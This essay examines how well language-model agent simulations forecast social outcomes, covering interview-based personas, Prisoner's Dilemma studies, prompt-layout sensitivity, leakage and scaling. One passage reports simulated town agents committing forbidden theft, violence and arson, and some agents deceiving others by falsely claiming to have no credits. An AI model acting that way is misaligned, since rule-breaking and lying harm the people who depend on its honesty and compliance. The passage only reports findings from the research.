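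Every decision by a model-driven agent requires a request to the model, so modellers have looked for ways to simulate many people with few requests. One way is to combine model-driven agents with agents that follow simple rules. In a simulation of online arguments over abortion, sexual harassment and racial justice, a language model ran the 300 most influential and active users, while 700 ordinary users followed simple rules for how opinions shift. Adding more ordinary users took almost no extra computation.

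The other is to ask the model once per type of person. Zhang and colleagues simulated where people live in Chicago with 241 types of household, defined by race, income, family and neighbourhood. The model gave one answer for each type in each part of the city, and the simulated households drew their moves from it, so two households of the same type on the same street differ only by chance. A run with 19,235 agents and 15 steps still needed about 275,000 requests.

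### One person's answers

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville project, went on to simulate real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours about their lives and views on current issues. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-standing survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the tests. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it the survey questions.

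Other researchers usually cite this study for its 85% figure. The first version of the study calculated it by dividing the model's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, because people don't answer consistently themselves. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the figure doesn't mean that the model got 85 answers in 100 right. Simulations that had only a person's demographic details reached about 70% on the same scale.

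The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reports raw figures. The last column below shows those figures divided by the participants' own consistency.

| How the answers to the General Social Survey were produced | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
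| Claude, with demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude, with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer, with no knowledge of the participant, already scores 75% on the scale behind the well-known accuracy figure. This method matches 59.3% of answers, and the useful range runs from there to 79.5%. The interview gets the model halfway through that range, and interview and survey answers together get it two thirds of the way. On this evidence, agents given only demographic details are barely more accurate than the most common answer. This is a problem for large simulations, because their agents often consist of an age, a region, an income and a political leaning.

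Decision trees, a standard statistical technique, did as well as the best of the simulations, reaching 72.6% from the participants' demographics and their other survey answers. But unlike the language model, the trees had to learn from other people's answers to the question they were predicting. That matters for delegation, because nobody can collect thousands of past answers about an AI system that no office has used yet.

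*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests how well a language model small enough to run on a laptop predicts answers to new survey questions. It measures error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the predicted results to match the real ones. On questions withheld from training, the error was 4.5% for the language model, 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics, and 5.6% for the assumption that every group answers like the whole country. The language model therefore improved on that assumption by about one respondent in a hundred. The withheld questions came from the same families of surveys as the training questions, so they were only partly new.

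Interviews helped less in economic games, which test how much people share and trust when money is at stake. Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations missed participants' choices in these games by 0.27 on average and the fullest simulations missed them by 0.29, while participants' second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people do to the choices that earned the most. A benefits office choosing between a cheap AI system and expensive caseworkers is probably more like a player in such a game than like someone answering a survey.

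Measuring accuracy person by person doesn't reveal that simulated samples also tend to vary too little. Their opinions tend to be too consistent as well, so a simulated person's view on one issue predicts their view on the next too well. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions of this sort, and the fullest simulations reduced the typical one by about half. In the threshold model of the appeals offices, the outcome depended on whether a few unusual offices were willing to go first. If the simulated offices are too alike, that model will give the wrong result even when the average office is simulated correctly.

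### The average effect of an experiment

A conditional forecast predicts the difference an action makes, so experiments are a more relevant test of a simulation than surveys. In an experiment, researchers give a random half of the participants a treatment, such as a message to read, and compare the two halves' average answers. Average effects could be easier to predict than individual answers, because errors about individuals partly cancel out.

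The evidence is fairly encouraging. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hewitt and colleagues as showing that language models can forecast average effects across a wide range of social science studies. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that simulations have predicted the results of interventions the model hadn't seen in some situations.

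Simulated people tend to respond too strongly to treatments, as they did in the five published experiments that Park and colleagues ran with their participants. Adding interviews and survey answers removed 46% of the exaggeration (uncertainty range 27% to 73%). If a message really moved opinion by two points and a demographic simulation put it at five, the richer simulation would put it at about 3.6. Such exaggeration is tolerable when the aim is to pick the more effective of two messages. It is a much bigger problem when small reactions influence other people's reactions over many steps, because the exaggeration can then grow with every step.

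These are also experiments on separate individuals. None of the participants could see what the others did and change their minds.

### Cooperation among 625 players

Testing whether simulated agents interact as people do requires data from people in the same interaction. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the others but everyone does badly if all of them try it. The players were arranged in a network, and in every round each chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. In each pair of neighbours, two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned nothing, and two defectors earned nothing.

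The researchers replaced the human players with language models, on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and on an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. They called the two moves green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise a famous game and play from what they had read about it. The nine models they tried, all of which anyone can download, cooperated at very different rates, and they continued with Meta's Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to that of the human players.

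The Llama 4 simulation matched the human players rather well in the aggregate. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. Like the human players, the simulated ones cooperated about equally often in both networks, although theory predicts that irregular networks help cooperation. The simulated players cooperated somewhat less than people did, at 29% on the grid compared with 37%. Some of the agreement comes from selection, since the researchers had picked Llama 4 for its aggregate fit.

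Individual simulated players, however, varied less than people in how often they cooperated. On the grid, the standard deviation was 7 percentage points for simulated players and 17 for people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also considered a population of identical players who cooperate at random with the average human probability. On the irregular network, this population matched the spread among people better than the language model did.

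The simulated players also followed different rules. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and the relation was roughly linear. Simulated players on the grid who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. For players who had just cooperated, the simulated probabilities were typically wrong by about 40 percentage points. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, that error fell to about 25 points, so the agents' lack of randomness explained only part of it.

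This is another case of equifinality, and a small calculation shows why it matters so much for conditional forecasts. In an invented group A, each person cooperates with a probability of 20% plus 0.4 times the share of others who cooperated last time. In group B, the probability is 45% minus 0.35 times that share. Cooperation settles at one third in both groups, so the overall rate can't distinguish them. Now suppose that a fifth of each group, picked at random, starts to cooperate every time. In group A the other members follow the example, and 41% of them cooperate. In group B the other members take advantage, and only 30% of them cooperate. A modeller who fitted rule B to people who really follow rule A would match the past cooperation rate but wrongly predict that the change makes the other members less cooperative.

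The appeals office that wants to delegate has the same kind of question about whether the other offices will follow it or hold back. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly conclude that an aggregate match can help forecast a limited total under conditions close to those of the test, but is inadequate for designing interventions.

The Chicago simulation raises the same doubt in a more realistic setting. Zhang and colleagues started from the 2010 census, moved 15% of households at random, and ran the simulation to see whether the city would segregate again. They measured segregation by the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly. For Black and White residents, the index was 0.835 in the census, fell to about 0.72 after the random moves, and rose to 0.782 in the simulation. The simulation also came within six percentage points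 of the census on the Hispanic–White and Asian–White indices. A rule that added up each household's preferences without a language model came closer on the Black–White index, at 0.839, but made Asian and White residents too segregated.

The language model had the best overall result, but much of that result came from the modellers' own inputs. They gave each household type an ideal percentage of neighbours of its own race, taken from sociological studies, and limited moves to prevent runaway sorting. Without the limits, the simulated city became more segregated than the real one. The simulation shows that these preferences and limits are enough to restore much of Chicago's pattern, though Schelling's much simpler households could also restore part of it.

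### What the model may already have read

When Poledna and colleagues tested their model of Austria, they could withhold the years they wanted to forecast. A language model's training text may already describe the years being forecast, a problem known as training-data leakage. If the model simulates an American household in March 2020, it may have the household expect the economy to collapse because its training text describes the collapse. The simplest protection is to test only on events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

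Two of the tests of SocioVerse2, the current version of Zhang and colleagues' platform, do this with official monthly statistics. One concerns consumer confidence, which statistical offices and universities measure by asking households about their finances, the economy and large purchases. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation in detail. It drew 5,000 households from a US government survey. For every month, OpenAI's GPT-4o received each household's description and the news and economic data available by then, and gave a probability for each possible survey answer. The program scaled the answers up to 250,000 households and blended the result with the previous month's official figure, because public confidence tends to change slowly.

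From January 2020 to March 2026, the simulation had lower average errors than twelve statistical forecasts in the US, the EU and Japan. Its lead over the best of them was 8% in the US, 4% in the EU and under 1% in Japan, and was clearest around dramatic events such as the Covid crash and the outbreak of war in Ukraine. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence changes when striking news reaches many households at once. But they also give March 2026 as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, so its training data could cover every month of the test. Leakage would also make the lead clearest around dramatic events, because the training data will cover those most heavily.

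Over the remaining three months, April to June 2026, the simulation missed the US index by 2.74 points on average, and the best of the statistical forecasts missed it by 3.53. Repeating the previous month's figure would have missed by 2.70 points. Neither publication reports this comparison, but it can be calculated from the official figures that Zhang and colleagues list. The project's website showed a separate set of predictions for the same months that missed by 1.49 points, but Zhang and colleagues leave these out of their main evaluation. Over the ten months from September 2025 to June 2026, the website's predictions missed by 2.07 points on average, and repeating the previous month's figure would have missed by 2.02.

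The other test covers a much longer period after the cutoff. The US purchasing managers' index comes from a monthly survey that asks manufacturers whether orders, production, employment, deliveries and stocks have improved or worsened. A value above 50 means that manufacturing is growing. Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 firms, using equations to update each firm's condition and a language model to answer the survey as the firm's purchasing manager. They set the model's cutoff at October 2023 and tested it on the next 32 months. The table gives average errors in index points.

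| Index and test months | Simulation | Rival forecast | Repeating last month's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US purchasing managers' index, November 2023 to June 2026 | 0.892 | 0.922 (market consensus) | 0.894 |
| US consumer confidence, April to June 2026 | 2.74 | 3.53 (best statistical forecast) | 2.70 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the simulation's margin over both benchmarks to the simulated survey, but its margin over last month's figure is only two thousandths of a point. The simulation correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall in 17 of 29 months (58.6%), compared with 15 (51.7%) for the market consensus. Random guessing would get 17 or more right nearly one time in four. A "mechanical-threshold twin" of the simulation, which judging by its name answers by fixed cut-offs, was right 65.5% of the time, though its average error was slightly larger.

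The researchers also removed parts of the simulation one at a time, using data from 2019 to 2021. Removing the firms' inertia increased the error in the level of the index from 4.87 to 5.91 points, while giving all firms the same persona reduced it slightly, to 4.70. Similarly, Di Domenico and colleagues found that 90 agents forecast Austria's GDP as well as nine million did. Both forecasts depended mostly on how the aggregate carries over from one period to the next, and hardly on the differences between the agents. For consumer confidence, however, removing the household personas raised the average error from 1.36 to 3.48 points, although Huang and colleagues measured this on months that the model's training data may have covered.

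Information about the outcome can also enter a simulation from outside the language model. Zhang and colleagues simulated German car buyers and matched each brand's monthly market share to within 0.44 percentage points on average, but they had adjusted the simulated shares with the real registration figures. They rightly call this a reconstruction and don't claim it is a forecast.

The newer a model is, the fewer events there are after its cutoff that it can't have read about, so the most capable models are the hardest to test this way. Test periods of three months, or even 32, are also short compared with the ten years in which the appeals offices lose their caseworkers.

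### Will larger models do better?

Today's failures would matter less if they were sure to disappear as models improve. Ziems and colleagues tested this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to the amount of computing used to train it. They took 85 models that shared a design and a collection of training text, and differed in computing by a factor of up to 100. Each model had to predict human responses in three kinds of data:

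- the answers that particular groups gave in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey
- people's choices in Psych-101, a large collection of psychology experiments
- the 2019 answers of Americans whom researchers had been surveying since 1986, given their earlier answers.

If *L* is the model's error, measured by how little probability it gave to what people really answered, and *C* is the computing used in training, the law is

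log *L* ≈ *β* log *C* + *α*

where *β* is negative when more computing helps. The formula fitted surprisingly well. Computing alone explained 85% of the variation in error for the opinion survey, 97% for the psychology experiments and 88% for the long-term study. Nobody had trained these models to simulate people, so they picked up the skill from ordinary web text.

The researchers then tested 35 more powerful models, with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to see how a lower error affects the share of correct predictions. In one of the psychology experiments, the best model was right 72% of the time, and the researchers estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times more computing. For opinions in Myanmar, where the models did worst, the researchers estimate that the error could approach zero with 83 times more computing. That seems too optimistic,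 because under the power law above, with their reported slope of −0.25, that much computing would still leave a third of the error.

Progress was uneven. A model's general ability, as measured by standard AI benchmarks, explained 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians but only 6% for Pakistanis. The places that models simulated less predictably were mostly those mentioned less often in the training text. For at least a third of the psychology experiments, the simulations showed little prospect of improving with scale, including some on attitudes to risk or applying a lesson from one task to a related one. The researchers took five of the experiments that seemed least likely to improve and trained models of different sizes on data from the collection. Larger models did significantly better on only one of them.

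Gains were slowest in predicting how people's lives and views develop, which is the kind of change structural effects depend on. The best model predicted 65% of the 2019 answers correctly. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would require over 1,000 times more computing, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% however large the models became. The best model had already learned from 3.6 trillion word fragments, so an increase of that size is hard to imagine. They warn that these estimates are rough extrapolations, well beyond the model sizes they measured.

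They also tested only base models, which haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants, and today's leading systems are more capable than any of the 35. The interview study hints that greater capability helps only a little. With the interviews, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% of people's own consistency, compared with 85% in the first version of the study. That is a small gain for two years of rapid progress, although the scoring may have changed between versions. Giving the model more information about each person helped far more.

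Ziems and colleagues studied only individual simulated people choosing from a list of answers. They left out simulations in which agents interact, because the modeller must then also decide who meets whom, in what order and with what information, and each choice can affect the result.

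## How much do the results depend on how the simulation is built?

Anyone who simulates a society has to decide who meets whom, how to word the personas, how much each agent remembers and which language model to use for all the agents. Two careful modellers may make different choices without either being wrong. If their results also differ, the results aren't robust, and it is hard to know which, if any, reflect the real society.

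### How a small difference grows

In a simulation, a change of wording can alter one agent's answer, which other agents read in the next round, and the first agent then reads their replies. In a survey, the change would affect only that one answer.

Suppose two players meet in every round of a game, and each cooperates with a probability of 18% plus 0.8 times the other's probability in the previous round. A different layout of the persona lowers the 18% to 8%. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time regardless of what the player does, this lowers the player's cooperation by ten points, from 58% to 48%. When two of these players meet, each also responds to the other's lower cooperation, and the rate they settle at falls from 90% to 40%. In general, if *d* is the change in each player's own inclination and *b* is how strongly each follows the other, the final change is *d*/(1 − *b*).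 If *b* is negative, because players do the opposite of their partner, interaction shrinks the difference, so at *b* = −0.3 a ten-point change becomes less than eight points.

### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma to measure how much results depend on how the simulation is built. If both players cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. One language model played both sides with the same persona, and the researchers ran every version of the simulation 30 times.

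The persona was a strategic participant who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent, and adapts. The researchers wrote this description as a short paragraph, a bullet list and a two-column table. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

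The same team published more detailed figures in October, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives changes in cooperation in percentage points, with an asterisk marking changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Paragraph replaced by list | Paragraph replaced by table | Largest gap between three descriptions of the game | Largest gap between four ways of showing past rounds |
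| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2* | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when its persona was written as a paragraph, 97% when it was a table, and 23% when it was a list. The list's separate closing line about staying strategic and competitive doesn't by itself explain the drop, because the table ends with the same line. The difference would be hard to predict from reading the three personas.

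The effect of a layout also depended on the opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph. A player can earn only 3 or 5 points a round against such a program, so GPT-5.2 must have exploited it almost every round with the table and almost never with the paragraph. Yet when both players had the table, they cooperated almost throughout. The same persona would therefore look ruthless or friendly depending on which experiment a researcher ran.

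To see what interaction adds, Ye and colleagues compared games between two copies of a model with games against four simple programs that follow fixed rules. For GPT-5.2, the gap between paragraph and list averaged 27 points against the programs and 75 between copies. It also grew for Claude Haiku, from about 32 points to 78, and for Gemini, from 7 to 36. For DeepSeek it shrank from about 10 points to 1. DeepSeek's tiny gap in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the layout. (The averages against the programs count every gap as positive, so chance variation makes them slightly too high.)

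Whether the agents saw the record of past rounds as a table or a narrative, and with or without summary statistics, made little difference to any model except possibly Gemini, whose results varied too much to tell. Describing the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points but had no clear effect on Claude Haiku.

Because cooperation can't exceed 100%, that 19-point rise means GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 81% of the time under the standard description of the game. It had the paragraph persona in that experiment, but the same paragraph produced 98% cooperation in the persona experiment. Some other difference between the two experiments apparently changed cooperation by at least 17 points.

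### Who is connected to whom

The team's other experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents, each with a short biography and an opinion on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents became active, saw up to five recent posts by their direct contacts, and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Opinions couldn't change, so the experiment measured only who interacted with whom. One measure was the share of reposts and replies that stayed within a camp (for, against or neutral). The other, assortativity, is 0 when agents mix at random and 1 when they interact only with their own camp.

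Ye and colleagues first varied how often the network connected like-minded agents, without changing anyone's number of contacts. In the three networks, the like-mindedness of connected agents was 0.02 to 0.10, 0.12 to 0.20 and 0.22 to 0.30. With GPT-5.2, the assortativity of the resulting interactions, measured on a similar scale, was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287, and the share of interactions within camps was 46%, 54% and 54%. These figures look more like a rise that levels off than a threshold. Ye and colleagues infer a threshold because the share crosses 50%, but that seems too strong, since there were three camps rather than two and agents favoured their own camp in all three networks.

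Next they varied which camp held the central positions, those of the few agents with many more contacts than the rest. When supporters of regulation held them, 76% of interactions stayed within a camp, compared with 69% when opponents did. Assortativity didn't differ significantly. The central agents' opinions therefore affected the strength of the echo chamber, but it existed in every version. All these shares are far above the 54% from the first experiment, although the networks had the same numbers of contacts and the same middle level of like-mindedness. Presumably some feature of the networks that the researchers didn't deliberately vary also matters.

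A sociologist would expect both changes to matter, and Ye and colleagues agree that sensitivity to them is no defect. That reasoning doesn't extend to the layout of a persona. In the October experiments, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time whether their persona was a list or a paragraph, but they often chose a different person to reply to or repost. The paragraph lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the difference between the least and most like-minded networks in May (0.145). For Gemini the effect was 0.035, and for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek it wasn't significant.

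The team also varied three other settings, and their effects differed between May and October. In May, GPT-5.2's results didn't change significantly when more agents were active in each round or when agents remembered four rounds instead of two, but showing agents ten posts instead of five raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. In October, the number of active agents mattered for all four models, while the number of posts no longer made a difference for GPT-5.2, with the average difference falling from 0.030 to 0.001. The team had changed its statistical tests in between, but that can't change an average difference, so the simulated results themselves must have changed. Repeating the study may therefore change which settings appear to matter.

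### One town under five models

Ye and colleagues varied one small thing at a time, while the company Emergence AI changed the language model and kept everything else the same in *Emergence World* (2026). The simulation ran for 15 days in a virtual town with over 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Ten agents with roles such as scientist or conflict mediator had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the program let agents commit them.

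| Model behind the ten agents | Crimes in the run shown | Agents alive at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| A mixture of the four | 352 | 3 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected to earn energy. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor, which the company itself describes as a rubber stamp.

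Emergence AI ran each version "several times" and found that the numbers varied but the general course stayed the same. It published one run of each and doesn't give the number of repeats. If there were five runs per model, and every Claude town was peaceful and every Gemini town violent, chance alone would produce that split about once in 126 tries. With three runs each, it would happen once in ten. A handful of runs can therefore give decent evidence that the model matters when the difference is this large, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a given ending occurs. A town that ends the same way five times out of five could still end differently up to 45% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

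Claims about smaller effects need more runs. The company reports that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But the accompanying technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), reports only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents, too few to show that the other agents made them behave worse. The Grok agents changed more, with violations falling from 4.6% of their actions among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town, but this result comes from three agents in one run. The two publications also give different crime totals for the mixed town, 352 and 237.

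The ranking of the towns also depends on the measure. Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the program's records and found the most confirmed deception in the Claude town. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when it still had some.

Emergence AI wasn't trying to imitate people, so none of these outcomes is an error. But a forecaster who had used the town to represent a human one would have predicted anything from orderly government to extinction, depending on which company's model they had picked. In a simulation of the appeals offices, differences between models are a source of error when a language model plays a human caseworker. If the model instead plays the AI assistant that the offices use, the simulation should represent those differences, and the modeller needs to know which assistant the offices will buy.

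### What modellers do about it in rule-based simulations

These problems predate language models. Larooij and Törnberg note that rule-based agent-based models are often mathematically chaotic, so a tiny change in starting conditions can lead to a very different outcome. Attempts to reproduce published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

The standard remedy is sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs systematically and measuring how far the output moves. The method that takes the least computation changes one number at a time, so a model with six uncertain numbers, each with five plausible values, needs only 25 settings. But this method can miss the effects of combined changes. In the row of 100 offices, raising the second office's threshold from 1 to 2 stopped delegation after one office. Lowering the third office's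 threshold from 2 to 1 doesn't affect the final count. Making both changes swaps the two offices' thresholds, so all 100 delegate, and testing each change separately would not reveal that the second cancels the first.

A full grid tests every combination of parameter values. Six parameters with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and a seventh multiplies that by five. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the computation needed for sensitivity analysis grows exponentially in this way. Modellers therefore often run the model a few thousand times with randomly drawn parameter values, then calculate how much of the variation in the output comes from each parameter, alone and in combination with others.

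All these methods need numerical inputs with known ranges, and a persona has no such inputs. There is no midpoint between writing it as a paragraph and writing it as a bullet list, and nobody can list every way to describe a benefits office. The language model has billions of numerical parameters, but outsiders can't see or change those of a closed model such as GPT-5.2. They can only swap the whole model for another, which changes all the parameters at once. The company may also withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment.

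The other obstacle is the number of runs needed. The Prisoner's Dilemma study had three personas, three descriptions of the game, four ways of showing the past and four models. Testing all 144 combinations 30 times each would take 4,320 runs. That is feasible for a ten-round game, but 4,320 runs of the Chicago simulation, at 275,000 requests each, would take about 1.2 billion requests. Ye and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they can't say whether, for example, the moral description of the game would also have raised cooperation with the bullet-list persona.

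### Matching the test to the claim

Because nobody can test everything, Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on what the modeller wants to claim. They distinguish three strengths of claim:

- An exploratory claim is that something could happen. It needs only modest evidence that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model.
- A mechanism claim is about why something happens, for example that like-minded ties cause polarisation. It needs tests of the personas, the memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way the modeller measures the outcome.
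- A policy claim is about what an intervention would do, and needs the most testing, because people may take the simulated effect for a prediction.

Simulations also need more testing when the stakes are higher and the agents can act more freely. To help modellers choose their tests, the researchers drew up a checklist called TRAILS. Eight of its items cover the simulated system, such as the model, memory and network, and five cover how the program presents that system to the language model, such as the layout, wording and order of instructions.

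A forecast about delegation is a policy claim with high stakes, so it belongs at the top of the scale. The team's five-step "audit card" shows what that would involve for the appeals offices. The modeller first states the claim, for example that fewer offices will be able to decide appeals without AI in ten years if the assistant accepts this office's request than if it declines. The modeller then lists possible changes to the simulation and separates those that matter to the claim, such as how many other offices hear of the decision, from those that shouldn't, such as the layout of the personas. The third step, before any runs, is to fix the alternatives, the models, the number of runs, and how much the result may change before the claim fails. After the runs, the modeller reports the size of every effect and labels the claim "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive".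 The claim is scope-limited if it holds only when offices watch the whole country and not just their own county, and implementation-sensitive if it reverses when the personas become bullet lists.

The sorting step is the weak point, because the modeller does it. Ye and colleagues classify the description of the Prisoner's Dilemma as relevant to claims about cooperation, although the payoffs are the same in all three versions. They therefore only have to respond to GPT-5.2's 19-point shift by saying which description they used. A modeller could defend many claims against inconvenient results this way. Fixing the categories in advance would help, but the team didn't preregister its own two studies.

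Their experiments also measure levels, such as the rate of cooperation, whereas the assistant needs the difference between two runs. A change of layout might shift both runs equally and leave the difference unchanged, or it might push both close to 100%, where an intervention can hardly raise the rate. An audit of a delegation forecast would have to test whether the difference itself changes, separately from the random noise between runs.

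### Would it be enough to report the spread?

Since results vary, researchers can run the simulation with many models and many wordings and report the whole range. This is better than publishing a single version because it makes it harder to pick the one with the most striking result. A conclusion that holds in every version also deserves more trust than one that appears in a few.

The range of results depends on what the modeller decides to include. Testing only DeepSeek V3.2 would have shown the layout of a persona changing cooperation by at most 8 percentage points. Adding GPT-5.2 would have raised that maximum to 75. There is no complete list of reasonable wordings to sample fairly from, so if nine out of ten versions predict that other offices will follow, that doesn't make it 90% likely. The average can also mislead. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98%, 97% or 23% of the time depending on the layout,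 and the mean of 73% isn't close to any of them.

Agreement between versions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from much the same text and can share mistakes. If every model exaggerates how strongly people react, for example, the forecasts may agree closely and all be wrong. The spread between forecasts therefore shows only part of the uncertainty.

Modellers could turn a range of language-model simulations into a proper forecast by giving more weight to the versions that match real outcomes, as Wiese and colleagues did with their economic model. There are no such outcomes yet for the appeals offices.

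## Has a simulation foreseen a structural change before it happened?

Some changes to markets and economies were simulated before they happened. The most demanding test of such a simulation has three parts: a researcher publishes a forecast of what will differ if a change of rules or technology goes ahead, the change then happens, and someone measures the result. Measuring the result is hard because nobody can observe the same market without the change. Three well-known cases pass parts of this test, and at least one simulation clearly failed it.

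### Penny prices on the NASDAQ

In 2001 the NASDAQ, an American stock market, cut its tick, the smallest step by which a share price can move, from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. Much of the trading went through market makers, firms that offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices is called the spread, and small investors pay it each time they trade.

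*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin 2012) describes a model that a team at BiosGroup, including Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin, began building around 1998 to work out what a smaller tick (the minimum price increment) would do. The simulated market traded one share, whose true value followed a random path. Investors received an inexact signal of that value, and some bought when the price looked low while others followed the trend. NASDAQ gave the team records that named the market maker behind each trade, so the team could copy real firms' strategies. For some simple strategies, the match was 60–70%. Other simulated market makers learned by trial and error, and when one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new strategy.

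One forecast concerned traders the team called parasites, who jump ahead of other people's orders. In the simulation, parasites made the market price stray further from the true value as the tick, the smallest allowed price step, got smaller (Outkin 2019, *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*). Suppose a pension fund offers to buy 50,000 shares at $20. A parasite bids one tick more and buys first. If the price rises, it makes a profit. If the price looks likely to fall, it can sell to the fund at $20 and lose only one tick per share. On 1,000 shares, it risks $62.50 with the old tick of 6.25 cents but only $10 with the new tick of one cent.

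NASDAQ began the switch to decimal prices on 12 March 2001. Outkin lists six forecasts that the team made beforehand. *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's book on the model (2007), compares those forecasts with the results. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) summarises the market's own report to the regulator. *Securities Markets* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits public policy for Congress, also covers what followed the switch.

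| Forecast for the smaller tick | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Prices will reflect the true value less well | Outkin cites strong but indirect evidence |
| Effects on investors' wealth will be unclear, with a possible fall | Outkin cites signs that some types of investor didn't benefit; GAO found lower trading costs for small and large investors |
| Market makers will change their strategies abruptly | Outkin reports unambiguous support |
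| Spreads may bunch at certain values more often | NASDAQ found significant bunching of quotes |
| Parasites may do better | NASDAQ found more jumping ahead; GAO found that large investors displayed fewer big orders because of it |
| Trading volume will rise, by perhaps 15% to 600% | NASDAQ reported a 1% rise (PLANSPONSOR) |

In the 2019 slides, Outkin counts five of the six forecasts as correct. The exception is presumably volume, the only numerical forecast. The score is a little generous, because the model's builders judged their own forecasts, and three of the forecasts were only that something "may" happen. The team had also already seen an abrupt change of strategy in trading data from 1997, when the tick fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The list doesn't include how far spreads would fall, the result that mattered most to small investors. NASDAQ reported that the average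 spread fell from 7.8 cents to 3.8.

The forecast about parasites is more impressive because the team predicted a particular behaviour and explained why the smaller tick would encourage it, and people who hadn't built the model judged the forecast right. GAO's interviews also show that large investors responded by splitting their orders into small pieces and making more use of trading systems that match orders anonymously. The team identified an undesirable side effect of a popular reform before it happened, though experienced traders may have expected it without a simulation.

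It is less clear how much the tick change contributed to what followed. The number of NASDAQ market makers fell from almost 500 in 2000 to about 260 in 2004, and their revenue fell by more than 70%. GAO warns that share prices were falling in the same years and that electronic trading was growing anyway.

### A simulation that got the size wrong

*Tick size and spreads* (Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka, 2004) simulated the same switch with a much worse result. In its model, market makers widen or narrow their spreads depending on how their profits and orders compare with their competitors'. The model first reproduced the fall in the average spread after the 1997 change. For the one-cent tick, the same method gave forecasts ranging from a 2.8% rise in the average spread to a 15.5% fall, which the paper called a reliable forecast of the real effects.

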